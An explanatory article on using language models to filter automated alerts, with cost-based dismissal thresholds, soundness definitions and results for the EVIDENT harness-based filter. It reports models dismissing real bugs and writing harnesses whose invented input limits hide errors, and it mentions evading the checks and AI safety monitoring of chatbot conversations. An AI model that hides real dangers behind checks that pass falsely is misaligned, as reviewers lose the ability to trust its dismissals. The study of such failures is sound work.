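# Using language models to filter alerts when missed dangers cost far more than false alarms

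## What an alert filter decides and what its errors cost

Alert filtering means sorting automated warnings before people read them, so that reviewers spend their time on the warnings most likely to matter. Some warnings come from static analysers, which look for bugs in code without running it, and dependency scanners, which look for known vulnerabilities in the outside libraries a program uses. Others come from systems that monitor company networks for intruders, or conversations with AI models for signs of violence and misuse. These tools often raise more alerts than people can read, and in many settings most alerts are wrong.

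Engineers now use large language models for part of the sorting. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how such models treat evidence from analysis tools, describes several designs. One system, LLift, uses a model to examine candidate bugs in the Linux kernel and discard those whose preconditions cannot hold. General-purpose coding agents can also remove most of security analysers' false alarms, but they risk suppressing real vulnerabilities too. That risk matters most where missing a danger does far more harm than reviewing a false alarm. People who build and study filters disagree about what can justify removing an alert that nobody will then review.

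### Detector, filter and reviewer

Suppose a function looks up a customer's record and, on the next line, reads the customer's address from it. If the customer doesn't exist, the lookup returns a null pointer, a reference to nothing, and trying to read the address crashes the program. This crash can happen only if some part of the program calls the function without first checking that the customer exists. A static analyser often cannot determine whether every caller makes this check, so it raises an alert for the line anyway.

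The detector is the tool that raises alerts. A filter, such as a language model, then reads each alert with the surrounding code and either keeps or dismisses it. A developer reviews the alerts that the filter keeps, and nobody reads the rest.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how people filter alerts at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The company's analyser, BkCheck, scans each code change, developers read every alarm, and a different reviewer then re-examines the alarms that the developers judged false. If a model filters alerts before a single human review, the reviewer instead checks only the alerts that the model kept, even though wrongly dismissing an alert is more dangerous than wrongly keeping one.

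A conversation with a chatbot can pass through a similar chain. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, that flag accounts for possible violence. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it as low risk. In June 2025 these systems flagged the ChatGPT account of the later suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight victims died the following February. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the user to the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. Survivors and victims' families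 have sued, alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that others in the company overruled them. OpenAI disputes this description of its decision, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The detector flagged that conversation, and staff discussed it. The outcome then depended on the standard they applied, because they judged that the danger met the standard for a ban but not the one for calling the police. OpenAI's description includes no separate filter between the automated flag and the staff. Such a filter would have decided whether any of them saw the conversation at all.

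The chain catches a danger only if all three stages catch it. In symbols:

chance of catching a danger = (chance that the detector raises an alert) × (chance that the filter keeps it) × (chance that the reviewer recognises it and acts)

Each stage's chance of success applies only to the dangers that the previous stage passed on. If each of the three stages succeeds 90% of the time, for example, the chain catches 73% of dangers. A filter can only lower this share, because it cannot recover a bug that the detector never reported. Reviewers also miss some dangers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) presents EVIDENT, a filter for warnings about Android kernel drivers, and reports that EVIDENT recovered a confirmed vulnerability that both manual review and a filter that relied on a model's decisions had overlooked.

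### Counting the errors

A real danger is an alert that points to a true bug, an exploitable vulnerability or harmful behaviour. A false alarm is an alert with nothing of the kind behind it. Du and colleagues collected 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, 105 of them real, and ran several model-based filters over them. One of these, LLM4PFA, combines static analysis with a language model to judge whether the program can ever follow the path that leads to the reported error. With Claude Opus 4 as the model, its published rates correspond to these counts:

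| | Filter keeps | Filter dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 92 | 13 | 105 |
| False alarms | 19 | 309 | 328 |
| Total | 111 | 322 | 433 |

The miss rate is the share of real alerts that the filter dismisses, here 13 of 105, or 12%. Most papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, here 88%. The removal rate is the share of false alarms that the filter dismisses, here 309 of 328, or 94%. Precision is the share of kept alerts that are real, here 92 of 111, or 83%.

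Plain accuracy, the share of all alerts that a filter sorts correctly, can be high even when the filter misses every danger. LineVul, an older learned classifier in the same study, scored 76% by calling every warning a false alarm, so it missed all 105 bugs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which concerns attack alerts in corporate security centres, pairs the miss rate with the share of alerts that an analyst still has to read, because a system that dismissed everything would leave the analyst nothing to read but miss every attack. In the table, that share is 111 of 433, about a quarter.

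Of the 322 alerts the filter dismissed, 13 were real dangers, or about 1 in 25. This figure is easy to confuse with the miss rate, but it also depends on how common real dangers are among the incoming alerts. If only 1 incoming alert in 1,000 were real and the filter's two error rates stayed the same, about 1 dismissed alert in 7,600 would be real. The filter would still dismiss 12% of the real dangers, and they would be rarer among the dismissed alerts only because they were rarer among the incoming ones.

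All these counts depend on someone's judgment of which alerts were real. At Tencent, those judgments came from the two rounds of human review, and the researchers left out cases that reviewers could not resolve. If both reviewers missed a bug, it is counted as a false alarm, and a filter that dismisses it is scored as correct. The vulnerability that EVIDENT recovered shows that such oversights happen.

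### Two opposite uses of the word "sound"

From here on, an analysis is called sound if it covers every possible execution of the program and so misses no error of the kind it checks for. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, defines soundness as "the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class". Soundness is a major reason there are so many false alarms. No procedure can give the right answer in every case for most interesting properties of programs, so a sound analyser must approximate and report any error it cannot rule out. Xie and colleagues weigh the harm from missed errors against computing time and the user's time. They expect users to give up speed and convenience for soundness mainly where a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

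A filter is sound if it never dismisses a real danger. Soundness is a stronger property than a miss rate of zero in a test because it covers every alert the filter could ever receive. A filter that dismisses nothing is sound, but it is useless. If a sound analyser passes its alerts to an unsound filter, the chain as a whole is unsound because the filter can dismiss real dangers that the analyser reported.

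Other publications define these terms differently, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends. SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a tool "sound" if it raises no false alarms and "complete" if it misses nothing, which is close to the reverse of the usage above. Criteria for testing analysers from NIST, the US standards agency, give a third definition: "Sound means every finding is correct". Under these criteria, a finding can be that a piece of code has a given weakness or that it does not, and one wrong finding disqualifies the tool.

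Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* uses the logician's definition, in which an analysis is sound when everything it claims is true. What soundness means in practice therefore depends on what the analysis claims. A sound verifier has no misses, because it claims that no errors remain, while a sound bug finder has no false alarms, because it claims that the bugs it lists are real. When a filter dismisses an alert, it claims that there is no danger behind it, so a sound filter never dismisses a real danger.

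Smaragdakis adds that no practical static analysis of whole programs is sound for a full modern language. Features such as reflection, which lets a running program choose what code to use from a name it has just computed, prevent soundness. Analyses that treat most of a language soundly but knowingly leave out a few such features are called soundy. A dismissal that relies on a soundy analysis may be wrong if the program uses the omitted features.

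### When dismissing an alert is worth the risk

In decision theory, the standard way to determine how certain a filter must be before it dismisses an alert is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule for classifiers in general. An alert filter has two possible actions, dismissing the alert or sending it for review. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, R the cost of reviewing it and M the cost of missing a real danger.

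Reviewing costs R, whether the alert turns out to be real or not. Dismissing costs nothing if the alert is false and M if it is real, so on average it costs p × M. Dismissing is the cheaper action when p × M is less than R, which gives the rule:

dismiss only if p < R / M

If a review costs 25 dollars and a miss costs 1,000,000 dollars, the threshold for reviewing an alert is a 25 in 1,000,000 chance that it is real, or 1 in 40,000. The review figure assumes 20 minutes of a developer's time at 75 dollars an hour, and 20 minutes is the upper end of the 10 to 20 that Tencent's reviewers spend on an alarm. An alert with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real is almost certainly false, but dismissing it saves only 25 dollars and has an expected loss of 1,000 dollars. Reviewing 1,000 such alerts would cost 25,000 dollars and find, on average, one real problem that would cost 1,000,000 dollars if missed.

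Elkan makes the same point with the example of a bank, which may rationally refuse a large credit card payment even when it is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, so in effect they use a cut-off probability of one half, which is 20,000 times too high for the alert just described.

The rule also applies to the Tencent table. Dismissing those 322 alerts saves 8,050 dollars of review at 25 dollars each but misses 13 real bugs, which is worthwhile if a missed bug costs less than about 620 dollars on average. An occasional crash that somebody will notice and fix the next morning may cost less than that, but a security hole that lets an attacker reach customers' data almost certainly costs more.

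The rule assumes that reviewers recognise the real dangers they see. If they recognise only half, a review is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to 1 in 20,000. The rule also assumes that reviewers have time to read the alerts. Once their day is full, reading one alert means leaving another unread, so 25 dollars no longer measures the cost of a review.

Estimating p is difficult in practice. A filter that is correctly 99.9% confident that an alert is false still leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alert is real, which is 40 times the threshold. Confidence figures are also often inaccurate. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a common family, tend to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to zero or one. This error does the most harm near zero, where the rule's threshold of 1 in 40,000 lies.

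M can be just as hard to determine, because the harm from a miss may not be financial. In the case of the flagged conversation, people died. Review there also involves more than wages, since strangers read private conversations, and OpenAI has argued that alerting the police more broadly could itself cause harm. People who agree on the formula can therefore still disagree widely about the threshold.

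### How little a test without misses shows

A natural way to justify a filter is to test it on alerts known to be real or false and count the real ones it misses. A count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Surgeons face the same problem when they report an operation with no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

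If a filter's true miss rate is m, the probability that it gets through n independent real dangers without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. This probability equals 0.05 when m ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A filter with a miss rate of 3/n would therefore pass the test one time in twenty. After 100 real dangers and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. Only real dangers count towards n, so a test with a million false alarms and 30 real bugs gives almost no information about misses.

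*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* reports a test in which EVIDENT, using the model GPT-5.5, dismissed 102 of 160 false alarms and none of the 40 confirmed bugs. That is a good result, but with only 40 bugs it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7.5%. At that rate, the alerts dismissed from a similar batch would include 3 real bugs and 102 false alarms, or 1 real bug in every 35 dismissed alerts. The cost rule allows only 1 in 40,000, so the upper limit this test alone can establish is more than a thousand times too high.

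Closing the gap by testing would require showing that the miss rate is below about 1 in 16,000, assuming the same mix of alerts and the same removal rate. That would take about 47,000 real bugs in a row without a miss. Even with ten months of records from a large company, Du and colleagues ended up with 105 real bugs.

Far less testing is needed when real dangers are rare. If only 1 alert in 1,000 is real, a miss rate of 1.6% already brings the average chance that a dismissed alert is real down to 1 in 40,000, and a test in which the filter caught all of about 190 real dangers would support that rate. Whether testing can ever be enough therefore depends a good deal on how common real dangers are in the stream of alerts. It also depends on whether the dangers in the test resemble later ones, which no formula guarantees. Even with an average of 1 in 40,000, a few of the dismissed alerts can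 be far more likely to be real. EVIDENT has the language model reconstruct the context of a warning and uses program analysis to determine whether the error can occur there, so its case does not rest on the count of 40.

There are three main views on what justifies dismissing an alert. The first is that a filter may dismiss an alert only when analysis has proved that there is no danger. The second is that a capable model's judgement is enough, even if it misses some dangers, because people stop paying attention to alerts that are nearly always false. The third is that any filtering method is acceptable if its operators set a limit on the miss rate beforehand and show by measurement that the filter stays within it.

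## The case for dismissing an alert only when analysis rules the danger out

People who want proof before any dismissal argue that dismissing an alert amounts to claiming that the error cannot happen, for any input or in any state the program can reach. One run in which the error happens is enough to confirm a bug, but harmless runs prove there is no bug only if they include every possible run.

Testing every possible run of a program is rarely feasible. In *The Eva plug-in*, Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would take 600 years to test a function on all its inputs, even if those inputs were just two 32-bit integers and each run took a billionth of a second. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence" (quoted in O'Hearn, 2020).

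A language model that judges alerts usually reads the code and explains why the error cannot happen. The explanation covers only the possibilities it mentions, so it can be convincing but wrong.

### A convincing explanation that fails

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* gives an example from an Android audio driver that has an array with 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. Another program sends the driver a list of numbers, and the first number, the count, determines how much of the array the driver fills. The driver rejects any count above 16, then copies the count into a variable n and fills slots 1 to n − 1. If n is at most 16, it writes no further than slot 15, so an alert about writing past the end of the array looks like a false alarm.

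The check does not stop negative numbers. The count arrives as a 64-bit integer, which can be negative, while n has only 32 bits. An attacker can send 17 − 2³², which is −4,294,967,279. This passes the check because it is not above 16. Copying it into n keeps only its lowest 32 bits, which here has the same effect as adding 2³², so n becomes 17. The driver then writes to slot 16, just beyond the end of the array. Other negative counts produce much larger values of n.

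This is the overlooked vulnerability mentioned earlier, and it corresponds to a 2021 vendor patch. The check and the loop look consistent to someone who reads only the nearby lines. The code is dangerous because of the count's type and the range of values an attacker can send, both of which come from elsewhere in the kernel.

If explanations can fail in this way, dismissing an alert requires a method that covers every execution, including those nobody thought of. Under the cost rule, an explanation could in principle justify a dismissal by making the danger improbable enough, but with the costs assumed earlier, that means a chance below 1 in 40,000. A model's explanations would have to be wrong extremely rarely to reach that level, and in the tests described below they were often wrong.

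### Analysing every execution at once

Abstract interpretation is a method of program analysis that tracks ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose a program reads one byte, a number between 0 and 255, from a network message. It divides the number by 32, drops the remainder and uses the result to pick a slot in an array whose slots are numbered 0 to 7. A tester would have to try all 256 inputs, but an analyser can divide just the ends of the range, which gives 0 and 7. Every other input gives a result in between, so no message can cause an access outside the array. If the program divided by 16 instead, the range would be 0 to 15 and the analyser would raise an alert.

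Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* explains why this amounts to a proof. Testing can miss a harmful execution because it examines only some of the possible ones. Abstract interpretation examines a superset, which contains every possible execution and usually some that can never occur. If nothing in the superset leads to an error, no possible execution does either.

The extra executions also cause the false alarms. Suppose a variable d is always either −1 or 1, and the program divides by it. An analyser that stores only the minimum and maximum records the range from −1 to 1. That range includes zero, so the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. An analyser that stored the two values separately would raise no alert. An abstract interpreter that works correctly can therefore raise false alerts, but when it raises none, the error it checks for cannot occur, and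 dismissing an alert requires that same reliability.

More precise analysis takes more computation, as Cousot notes, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the program. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions produce more than a billion combinations, and an analyser that kept all of them apart would not finish in any practical time. Analysers that handle large programs merge the combinations, which produces many of the alerts that people then want to filter. An analysis precise enough to remove those alerts would take too much computation to run on the whole Linux kernel.

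Another option is for the analysis to answer only where it can guarantee the answer. Smaragdakis reports that such an analysis for Java gave usable results for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues write in *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* that sound analysis has become indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, where a failure can be catastrophic, but has seen limited use in desktop and web software. Their report on a 2025 research seminar lists combining language models with static analysis among the field's four most relevant open problems.

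### How EVIDENT makes a precise analysis affordable

EVIDENT avoids analysing the whole kernel because a small part of a program is often enough to settle an alert. If the line before an array access rejects every index that is too large or negative, the access is safe wherever the index came from. It is difficult to extract the right code and recreate the conditions in which it runs. Programmers call the small program that does this a harness.

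Writing a harness by hand takes longer than reading an alert, so proving individual alerts false this way makes little economic sense. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) wrote harnesses for functions in embedded operating systems. The ones they timed took a median of 72 minutes each, several times what Tencent's reviewers spend on an alert. EVIDENT has a language model write the harness instead, for about 50 cents an alert.

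The process begins with the detector's report, which lists the untrusted input, the operation that may go wrong, the steps by which the input reaches that operation, and the chain of functions that leads there. In the audio driver, the value goes from the caller's list to n, then to the loop counter, and finally to the write into the array. The model cannot change any of this information.

The model then chooses where on the chain of functions the harness should start. A harness that starts far from the suspect operation has to recreate more of the kernel's state, while one that starts close by skips checks that earlier functions make on the input. Skipping them lets in inputs that the real kernel would reject, which may keep a false alarm but cannot hide a bug. The model looks up definitions in the kernel's source, writes C code that creates and links the necessary objects, and calls the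 driver's own code, compiled with the kernel's real settings.

At this point the model could, like a careless reviewer, assume that the count always lies between 0 and 16 because it normally does, and write that range into the harness. The analyser would then correctly find no error in the harness, but the real driver would still contain the bug. EVIDENT therefore does not let the model choose numbers. The model marks which values are inputs, and each input is automatically given every value its type allows.

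For the driver's count, that means every value from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. The driver's check lowers the top of the range to 16 but doesn't exclude negative numbers. Once the program copies a value from that range into 32 bits, n could be any 32-bit integer. The loop could then run past slot 15, so the analyser cannot rule out the error and EVIDENT keeps the alert.

Before EVIDENT accepts the analyser's result, it runs three checks on the harness:

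- **Input range.** The inputs must still have their full ranges when the driver's code starts. In one harness, the model gave an index its full range and then added a line that returned early if the index was too large. That line removed exactly the values that could have caused the error.
- **Reaching the operation.** The analysis must get as far as the operation in the alert. In another harness, the model built an object with its fields in the wrong places. The analyser hit an invalid memory access early on and stopped, so it had nothing to report about the operation in question.
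- **Following the reported route.** The analysis must not skip a step on the way and then reach a later one. One model left a function pointer empty, and the driver took a fallback route to the same operation without passing through the step that the detector had reported.

If a check fails, the model receives the result and can repair the harness. If no version passes, EVIDENT keeps the alert. A harness that passes goes to Eva, an abstract interpreter for C from the Frama-C analysis platform. Eva runs a quick analysis and, if that finishes, a more precise one lasting up to 15 minutes.

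EVIDENT dismisses an alert only if the harness passes all the checks and Eva rules out the error. If the analysis times out, fails or gives an inconclusive result, the alert goes to a person. Most failures therefore lead to a human review rather than a missed bug, except when a faulty harness passes the checks.

### Results on 200 driver alerts

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* compares EVIDENT with filters that leave the decision to a model. All of them received the same 200 Android driver alerts, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. BugLens guides the model through structured steps and retrieves code for it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could search the complete kernel source and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. The researchers ran each filter three times on each alert and used the majority result. If a filter reached no decision on an alert, the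 alert counts as kept.

| Model | Filter | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to be cautious | 123 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
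| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |

EVIDENT removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and dismissed none of the confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, the filters that let the model decide removed about 77 to 79% of the false alarms but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs.

BugLens with GPT-5.5 is more accurate than EVIDENT, at 76.5% against 71%, but the comparison changes once the cost of missed bugs is included. EVIDENT leaves a reviewer 98 alerts to read, compared with 59 for BugLens. The 39 additional alerts include 25 false alarms and 14 real bugs. At 25 dollars a review, reading them costs 975 dollars, or about 70 dollars for each bug that BugLens would have hidden. That is a low price for catching almost any security bug in an operating system kernel, provided reviewers have time to read the alerts and recognise the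 bugs in them.

In the cautious version of Codex, the researchers told the agent to prioritize avoiding missed bugs, to take more care before dismissing an alert, and to keep the alert or abstain when uncertain. Misses fell from 18 to 11, and the agent still dismissed 123 false alarms, only one fewer than before, so the instruction is clearly worth including. But the 11 misses were still more than a quarter of the real bugs, and the agent dismissed them even though it was allowed to abstain. It abstained on only four alerts, all of them real bugs. This version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and a stronger model may miss fewer.

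Weaker models made EVIDENT less useful without making it miss any of these bugs. GPT-5.4 mini failed to produce a usable analysis for 47 of the 200 alerts, compared with one for GPT-5.5, and all 47 went to a person. With every model, EVIDENT dismissed 64 to 68% of the false alarms on which it reached a result.

One alert shows how the same model can do better when it has less to decide. A driver copied a user-supplied number of items into two arrays after checking the number against a limit. The source code used one name for the limit and another for the size of the arrays, and both stood for 18. Under BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini recognised that it needed to compare the two but never looked up their values, so it kept a false alarm. Under EVIDENT, the model only had to build a harness that called the driver. Compiling the harness filled in both values, and Eva found no possible error.

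### Which restrictions prevent the misses

The researchers also removed parts of EVIDENT to test which ones matter, using GPT-5.5 throughout. They first let the model choose the input values and switched off the three checks. This version dismissed 9 real bugs, and in 8 of those cases the model had restricted an input too much. It also dismissed 116 false alarms, more than the full system. Invented limits on inputs make any error harder to reach, so they lead the filter to dismiss real bugs as well as false alarms. A high removal rate therefore doesn't show that a filter of this type works well.

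Restoring the full input ranges without adding the checks reduced the misses from 9 to 1. Adding the checks brought them to zero, and applying the checks to the harnesses from the version with one miss also prevented that miss. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule about inputs. The direct evidence for the checks is weaker, because they prevented only one miss in this comparison. For six confirmed bugs, the checks also rejected harnesses that the three other models could not repair, but the experiment does not show whether Eva would have missed those bugs.

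In another version, the researchers kept the full system's harnesses and Eva's results but let GPT-5.5 make the final decision, so the model could combine Eva's evidence with its own reading of the code. This version did slightly worse than the full system on both counts, dismissing 98 false alarms instead of 102 and 4 real bugs instead of none. For three of the four bugs, the model reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, which is also what makes the audio driver deceptive. For the fourth, it judged the operation safe and disregarded Eva's alert.

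With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT kept 58 false alarms, for several reasons. In 22 cases, the code contained the necessary safety checks, but Eva was too imprecise to prove that they worked. In 21, the analysis replaced a function with a simplified version that lacked a guarantee the real one provides. Nine harnesses left out a check that the calling code performs. Some cases had more than one of these causes. Better analysis could resolve many of them without giving the model more authority.

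### Whether the harness is faithful to the program

Eva's proof about the harness applies to the real driver only if every way of triggering the bug in the driver also exists in the harness, which EVIDENT does not prove. Proving it would require the precise whole-program analysis that the harness was meant to avoid. The checks catch certain known mistakes but miss others. For example, a harness could return early whenever two lengths differ. Each length would keep its full range, so the input check would pass, but a bug that needs unequal lengths could not occur in the harness. EVIDENT also assumes that the model will not deliberately evade the checks. It is therefore not a sound filter by the definition used here, even though it relies on a sound analyser.

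Harnesses do hide bugs, including harnesses written by people. The evidence comes from bounded model checking, a related technique that examines all executions up to a fixed limit, such as a certain number of passes through a loop. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,005 harnesses from 24 open-source projects, most of them apparently written by people. They found specification errors in 35. In 11 of those, the error could exclude relevant executions or leave a check with nothing to test. One harness was supposed to separate ordinary addresses from two special ones, A and B. Its condition was true if an address differed from A or from B, which every address does. The proof for ordinary addresses therefore covered no addresses, yet the tool reported success.

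Amusuo et al. measured how often this kind of problem leads to a miss. They put 89 known memory bugs back into four embedded operating systems, and colleagues wrote the harnesses without knowing what the bugs were. The harnesses exposed 66 of the bugs. Another 8 appeared only after the researchers raised a harness's limit on loops or text length (5 bugs) or added code from another file (3 bugs). A filter that relied on the original harnesses would have dismissed at least those 8 real bugs, or 9% of the 89. The remaining 15 stayed hidden, 10 of them because the tool ran out of memory.

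EVIDENT would avoid some of these errors. Abstract interpretation covers loops of any length, so it has no loop limit to set too low. Cousot does not regard bounded model checking as proof, because an error can occur after the limit. EVIDENT also starts from a particular alert, so it can check whether the analysis reaches the operation in question. A harness that leaves out the relevant file will often fail that check. Amusuo and colleagues found an expert's harness that fixed a network packet's length at an invalid value and so exercised only about 11% of the code. EVIDENT's input rule forbids fixing a length in this way.

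The better reply is that a harness makes the model's assumptions visible. A reviewer who doubts a dismissal can read the harness, rerun the analysis, or add a fourth check and apply it to every earlier dismissal. A written explanation offers much less to test. This is a persuasive reason to prefer EVIDENT to filters that rely on a model's judgement, but it does not make the result a proof about the kernel. Saying that EVIDENT has "proved" an alert false omits the condition that the harness's assumptions are correct.

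### How much 40 bugs can show

The upper limit of 7.5% calculated earlier for EVIDENT's miss rate assumes that the 40 test bugs are independent and resemble future ones. But 39 of them came from a single detector, SUTURE, and from two groups of drivers, for sound and for a type of hardware connection called I2C. The other detector's 74 alerts included only one bug. Bugs in the same drivers tend to resemble each other, so the test may be less informative than its size suggests. Running four models does not enlarge the sample, because all four were tested on the same 40 bugs.

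The researchers also developed the checks on harnesses for these same 200 alerts. They used a different model to develop them and finalized them before the evaluation, which reduces the problem. Still, the checks target mistakes that models made on this code, and other code may lead to different mistakes.

The test is convincing evidence that EVIDENT misses fewer bugs of this kind than filters that let the same model decide, though it doesn't establish how low EVIDENT's own miss rate is. If EVIDENT had the cautious Codex agent's 27.5% miss rate, it would catch all 40 bugs only about once in 390,000 attempts, assuming the bugs were independent. Even if the bugs are somewhat similar, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

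Supporters of proof can answer that their confidence comes from how the system works, much as an engineer trusts a bridge because of calculations and not only because earlier bridges stood. That is reasonable for the part of the system that Eva covers. But no comparable theory supports the faithfulness of the harness, so the count of 40 remains the main evidence for it.

### Dangers that nobody has defined formally

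Eva can rule out an error only if someone has stated precisely what the error is. This is easy for the audio driver, because the error is a write to a slot number above 15. EVIDENT does not determine whether an attacker could exploit the bug on a real phone. Many other dangers are not errors of this kind. For example, a web shop may show one customer another customer's orders without any invalid memory access.

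Programmers can define some of these dangers themselves. Kolyakov and colleagues found that most of the projects they studied check requirements of their own. An encryption library, for instance, requires that the output be either unchanged or wiped if encryption fails. Language models can help write such requirements too. *SpecSyn* (2026) presents a method in which a model writes formal specifications and refines them based on whether they distinguish the program from altered versions of it.

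A formal requirement can also be wrong, and then the proof establishes the wrong thing. In s2n-tls, another encryption library, a check was missing a pair of brackets, so it could pass whenever the upper part of a number was not zero, even if the number was incorrect.

For other alerts, no one knows how to write the requirement. Whether a conversation with a chatbot reveals a plan to hurt someone depends on what the person means and may do later, and no range of values captures that. Supporters of proof can accept this, because their rule keeps any alert that hasn't been proven safe. But a filter that follows this rule would dismiss none of these alerts, so people would have to read them all. If there are more than they can read, some will go unread without anyone having judged them safe.

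## The case for accepting some misses to keep alerts worth reading

Many people who build bug-finding tools judge a tool by how many real bugs developers fix because of it. An alert adds nothing to that total until someone reads and believes it. By this standard, a filter that dismisses a few real dangers may do better than one that dismisses none but passes on so many false alarms that reviewers run out of time or stop looking. Static-analysis researchers worked out this argument for their own tools before language models existed, and it applies in much the same way to a model that filters alerts.

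### Why toolmakers gave up soundness

In 2005, Xie and colleagues complained that researchers sometimes dismissed a tool as unsound without asking how many bugs it found. They argued that soundness can be judged good or bad only for a specific application, after estimating the costs there. They predicted that useful unsound tools would come first in almost every area, because a designer who insists on soundness has fewer ways to make a tool fast and usable. Programming languages had followed this pattern. C and C++ had deliberately unsound type systems, and Java, the first widely used language meant to have a sound one, appeared only in the mid-1990s. Xie and colleagues also noticed that users of sound tools sometimes switch off part of the analysis to get rid of false alarms.

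Facebook's RacerD shows that trying to miss fewer bugs can produce too many false alarms for a tool to be used. RacerD looks for data races, bugs in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Its designers wanted reports that developers would act on and did not try to find every race. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) describes two attempts to make RacerD miss fewer races by following references to memory more closely. Each attempt produced so many false alarms that Facebook never put it into production. Developers fixed over 2,500 races reported by the version that missed more.

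Gorogiannis and his co-authors also proved that an idealised version of RacerD, under stated assumptions, reports only real races. Their theorem counters the charge that an unsound tool must be a collection of tricks. It protects developers' time, but it doesn't cover the races that RacerD misses, which matter more when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. The evidence on missed races is observational. According to Distefano and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, nobody had observed a missed race in the Android apps in the year to March 2018, apart from three caused by programming errors in the analyser. That count would not include a race that caused trouble but was never traced.

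### What analysers leave out

Smaragdakis and nine other researchers introduced the word "soundy" in *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015). The paper defends knowingly leaving features out of an analysis but criticizes the many papers that mention such omissions only in passing, because a casual reader may conclude that the analysis is sound.

JavaScript's eval, which runs a piece of text as code, is a typical omission. Suppose a web page joins the word "show" to whatever the visitor picks from a menu and passes the result to eval. If the visitor picks "Invoice", the page runs a function called showInvoice. The program contains no explicit call to that function, so an analyser that treats eval as doing nothing will mark the function as never running and a bug inside it as harmless. To be sound, the analyser would have to assume that eval might call any function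 and change any variable, and it would then report possible errors almost everywhere. Most toolmakers therefore ignore eval unless the analyser can work out the text in advance.

Reflection causes the same trouble in Java, even in code that a person can follow at a glance. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example of a program that stores the name "Target" in a variable, asks Java for the class with that name, creates an object from it and calls the object's hello function. The Java analyser OPAL recognises the class only if the request contains the name itself. Here the request contains a variable, so OPAL records no call to hello and doesn't warn the user that one may be missing.

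C's setjmp and longjmp functions let a program jump from deep inside one function back to a point it saved earlier, skipping everything in between, including code that would have released memory. Java programs can also call code written in other languages, which a Java analyser usually doesn't read. These features are common. Livshits and his co-authors write that very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval, and that an analysis of Eclipse, a large Java program, will probably omit most of the code if it ignores reflection. They ask researchers to state what an analysis leaves out and to measure how much that matters for the programs they test.

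Requiring proof before the filter dismisses an alert would not ensure that every danger is caught, because the detector already misses some. But the few misses the filter adds are no less harmful because of that.

### When reviewers have time for 200 of 1,000 alerts

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real, and the reviewers have time to read only 200 but recognise every real danger among those they read. Without a filter, they read 200 alerts chosen at random and find about 10 of the 50 dangers.

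Now suppose a language model filters the alerts first. It misses 12% of the real dangers and removes 95% of the false alarms, roughly the rates of LLM4PFA at Tencent. The reviewers can read everything it keeps and find 44 dangers. A more careful filter misses no dangers but removes only 64% of the false alarms, as EVIDENT did with GPT-5.5. It leaves 392 alerts, so the reviewers read about half of them and find about half of the dangers.

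| Filter | Real dangers kept | False alarms kept | Dangers found in 200 reviews | Dangers found in 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 10 | 20 |
| Misses 12%, removes 95% | 44 | 48 | 44 | 44 |
| Misses none, removes 64% | 50 | 342 | 25 | 50 |

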